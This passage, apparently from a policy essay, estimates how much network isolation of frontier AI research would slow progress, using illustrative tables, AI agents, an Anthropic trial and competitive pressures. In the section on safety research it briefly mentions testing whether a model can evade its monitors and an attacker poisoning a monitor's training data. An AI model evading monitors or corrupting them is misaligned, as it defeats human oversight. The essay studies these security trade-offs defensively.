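where both inputs start at 1. If labour falls to 0.80 and computing power stays the same, the pace falls to about 0.90. The square root is an assumption too. If labour matters less than this, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the two-zone network slows progress by 6%, and with an exponent of 0.7 it slows progress by 14%.

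| Regime | Pace of progress | Time for a 12-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only limits | 98% | 12.2 months |
| Two-zone network | 90% | 13.4 months |
| Full isolation | 78% | 15.3 months |

These delay estimates may be too low, because the formula assumes that the company uses its chips as efficiently as before. Slow feedback can leave chips idle while a researcher waits for approval, or lead her to start a large experiment that a quick look at the previous results would have ruled out. If this wastes 10% of the computing power, the two-zone network slows progress by 15% instead of 10%.

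Some projects also have steps that must be done in order. If a project needs 50 rounds of experiments, each taking an eight-hour day and depending on the one before, a two-hour approval for every round adds 100 hours, or 25%. Adding researchers or chips would not reduce this delay. But researchers who can run fewer experiments may plan them better, which would recover some of the loss.

### AI agents inside the boundary

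AI agents, which carry out research tasks with little supervision, don't queue at lockers or drive to a secure office. If they do most of the work, delays to people might matter less, depending on how well agents can replace people.

For example, agents might contribute four times as much labour as the researchers, while isolation reduces only the researchers' contribution, by 20%. If agents can do anything a researcher does, total labour falls from 5 units to 4.8, a loss of 4%. But in the weak-link model that Demirer and colleagues applied to programming, with equal weights as before, the loss is almost 20%. In that model, the agents' work is of little use until a person has chosen the problem or checked the result, so researchers' time is still the scarce input.

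Agents also need packages and files from outside. At the rate assumed for the rehearsal, 1,000 researchers would submit about 800 requests a day. If agents submitted four times as many, the total would be about 4,000 a day. The company would then have to automate most of the checks, hire many more reviewers or limit agents to what is already inside. The last option is the safest, but agents would lack the newest software and papers.

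Dean expected automation to allow a much smaller staff. His forecast is part of AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, in which the leading US developer cuts the number of people with access to its latest methods from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027, then to about 100. Dean's estimate of the share of the US company's employees who work for a foreign power goes up to 1%. At that rate, a group of 2,000 would include about 20 spies and a group of 100 would include one. A small group also spends much less time in total on security procedures. But the other 1,900 people have to find different work, and fewer people are left to notice when the AI agents are wrong.

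### Anthropic's trial

The most useful new evidence should come from a trial at Anthropic. The company's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the original February plan for a "mock secure research environment", which would simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical security on a very small scale, partly to measure the effect on productivity. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years.

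In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built the prototype. Most of the effort had gone into environments where it could run its usual workloads and test how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. That plan covers *inference*, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Isolating inference is a much smaller step than isolating research. Anthropic didn't say whether it still doubted that isolated networks were feasible.

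It also didn't publish a figure for lost productivity. Even a rough one would be better evidence than the assumed percentages in the table, but it would probably be too low for a whole company. The trial put little work into physical security, so it can't have measured much of the time people spend getting in and out of secure rooms. A small trial also can't show how long requests take when 1,000 people share the reviewers. If Anthropic published the number of requests per person, others could estimate the queue.

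### What happens to safety research

Isolation could slow safety research more than other work, because safety researchers often need the strongest model itself, for example to test whether it can evade the systems that monitor it.

In an invented example, safety researchers spend 80% of their time on the strongest model, other researchers spend 30%, and isolation makes everyone 30% less productive during that time. The safety researchers lose 24% of their output and the others lose 9%. If safety research also depends more on labor than on chips, with a labor exponent of 0.8 compared with 0.5 for other research, its pace falls by 20%, while the pace of other research falls by only 5%. In that case, a developer that adopted isolation for safety would understand its models less well, relative to their capabilities, than if it had left its network open.

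But isolation also protects safety research. An attacker might make a monitoring system ignore dangerous behaviour by planting a few bad examples in its training data, and this could be easier than stealing a huge file of weights. And a stolen model no longer has its developer's safeguards around it. These benefits could easily outweigh a 20% delay, though nobody has measured them.

The company can also reduce the delay for safety teams by giving them their own reviewers and, before it closes the network, building the adjustable analysis tools they need. Outside testers could work inside the boundary as vetted residents. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually have, and plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support this.

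### Who would pay for it alone

People who work on security and on safety mostly agree that isolation would be a heavy burden, but they disagree about whether a company can sustain it while its rivals don't. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, thought protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks was roughly the most that Anthropic could introduce without heavily interfering with its work. That is close to SL4, one level below what the SL5 Task Force wants to make possible. This was his own opinion, and most of his colleagues would have disagreed with at least some of the essay.

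Two years later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams. But it says the company can't commit even to that on its own, because if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the company dropped an earlier commitment to pause but didn't weaken any protection already in place. GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative.

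Anthropic has an interest in an argument that excuses it from an expensive promise, but the arithmetic partly supports that argument. Under the two-zone network, a company ahead of its rivals loses about 1.3 months of its lead every year. In return, a rival becomes less likely to steal the model and wipe out the whole lead at once. The table shows how much each regime would have to lower the annual chance of such a theft to be worth having for competitive reasons alone.

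| Regime | Lead lost each year | Cut in risk needed with a 3-month lead | Cut in risk needed with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only limits | 0.2 months | 8 percentage points | 2 points |
| Two-zone network | 1.3 months | 42 points | 10 points |
| Full isolation | 2.6 months | 87 points | 22 points |

A company only three months ahead would need to be almost certain of a theft before full isolation was worthwhile. With a year's lead, the same rules might be reasonable. Close competition therefore discourages isolation just when several companies have models worth stealing.

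This calculation includes only the company's own losses. If thieves used the model to attack hospitals or design a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people. For society, even a 39% loss of output at one company could be small compared with that harm. But the company would bear the loss of output, while others would get much of the benefit.

If all the leading developers adopted the same controls, none would lose its lead to the others. They would also need somewhat less protection, because under Anthropic's recommendations, companies bound by a credible common safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Foreign governments outside the agreement would still be a threat, and foreign developers would still gain ground.

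Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will match them or delay its own work until it can. If a single rival introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply. Because developers publish so little about their security, each can suspect the others of doing less than they claim. Outside inspectors who publish only each developer's overall level of security would help.

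A government could impose the same rule on every developer. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports a restriction in December that applied to several companies at once. It covers one field of research and doesn't isolate anybody, but a company that obeys it doesn't fall behind the others it applies to. Many employees want the government to do more, and Clark reports that about 1,337 of them signed a statement asking the US to help them control the pace of AI progress. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objects that "pacing" could mean many different policies, and that slowing AI would delay its benefits, including economic growth. The objection about delay also applies to compulsory isolation, since a rule that slowed every developer by 22% would slow useful discoveries too.

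### Keeping the option open

The SL5 Task Force's plan is to prepare now and switch to full isolation within six months of a decision, which would postpone this dispute. In the example, each year without full isolation saves the output of 390 researchers, minus whatever the preparations take.

But the company has to decide six months before it needs the protection, and the evidence may not be clear by then. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. A company that switches a year too early has 39% lower output for that year, while one that switches six months too late leaves the most valuable model it has ever made exposed to theft for those six months.

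Time is also short. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that AI research will be automated before anyone reaches SL5 unless there is a change of course. Dean's scenario allowed about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 even with the government treating it as a top priority, so a developer that has prepared nothing doesn't have a six-month option.

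### Signs that the rules will last

A company that does switch needs to know whether people are still working under its rules. An early sign is the number of exceptions in force, which can grow even if managers grant them at a steady rate. If they grant 20 a month and each lasts six months, the number levels off at 120. If exceptions never expire, there are 240 after a year and 480 after two, and the rules cover fewer and fewer people's work. When many exceptions are for the same thing, the company should create an approved way to do it.

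Queue times show where researchers are likely to work around the controls next. Averages can hide long waits, so the company should track the slowest tenth of requests for each team. If safety researchers wait longer than everyone else, isolation is slowing the work it was partly meant to protect.

The company could track workarounds by repeating the same random check of 300 machines or transfers every quarter. A rise from three violations to nine could be chance, so the company should repeat the check before it punishes anyone or tightens a rule. If the second result is also high, it should look at the queues before doing either.

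In the example, if more resignations raised annual turnover from 10% to 15%, the company would have to replace 50 more people a year. If each replacement meant losing four months of output, as in the earlier example of a contractor waiting for a clearance, the total would be about 17 years of work, which is small compared with 390. But departing staff will also naturally remember important research findings, as Bowman points out, so controls that push researchers to a competitor may leak the ideas they were supposed to protect. The company should compare resignations on the high side with those among similar staff on the low side, and look separately at the people whose work matters most.

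Competitors' actions may determine whether the controls last, even if everything inside the company is going well. Managers who have accepted a 22% slower pace will face great pressure to relax the rules when a competitor releases a better model. They can prepare by writing down, before they adopt the controls, how far behind they are willing to fall, which controls they would relax first and who has to agree. Otherwise they will probably make those decisions in the week of the competitor's release.
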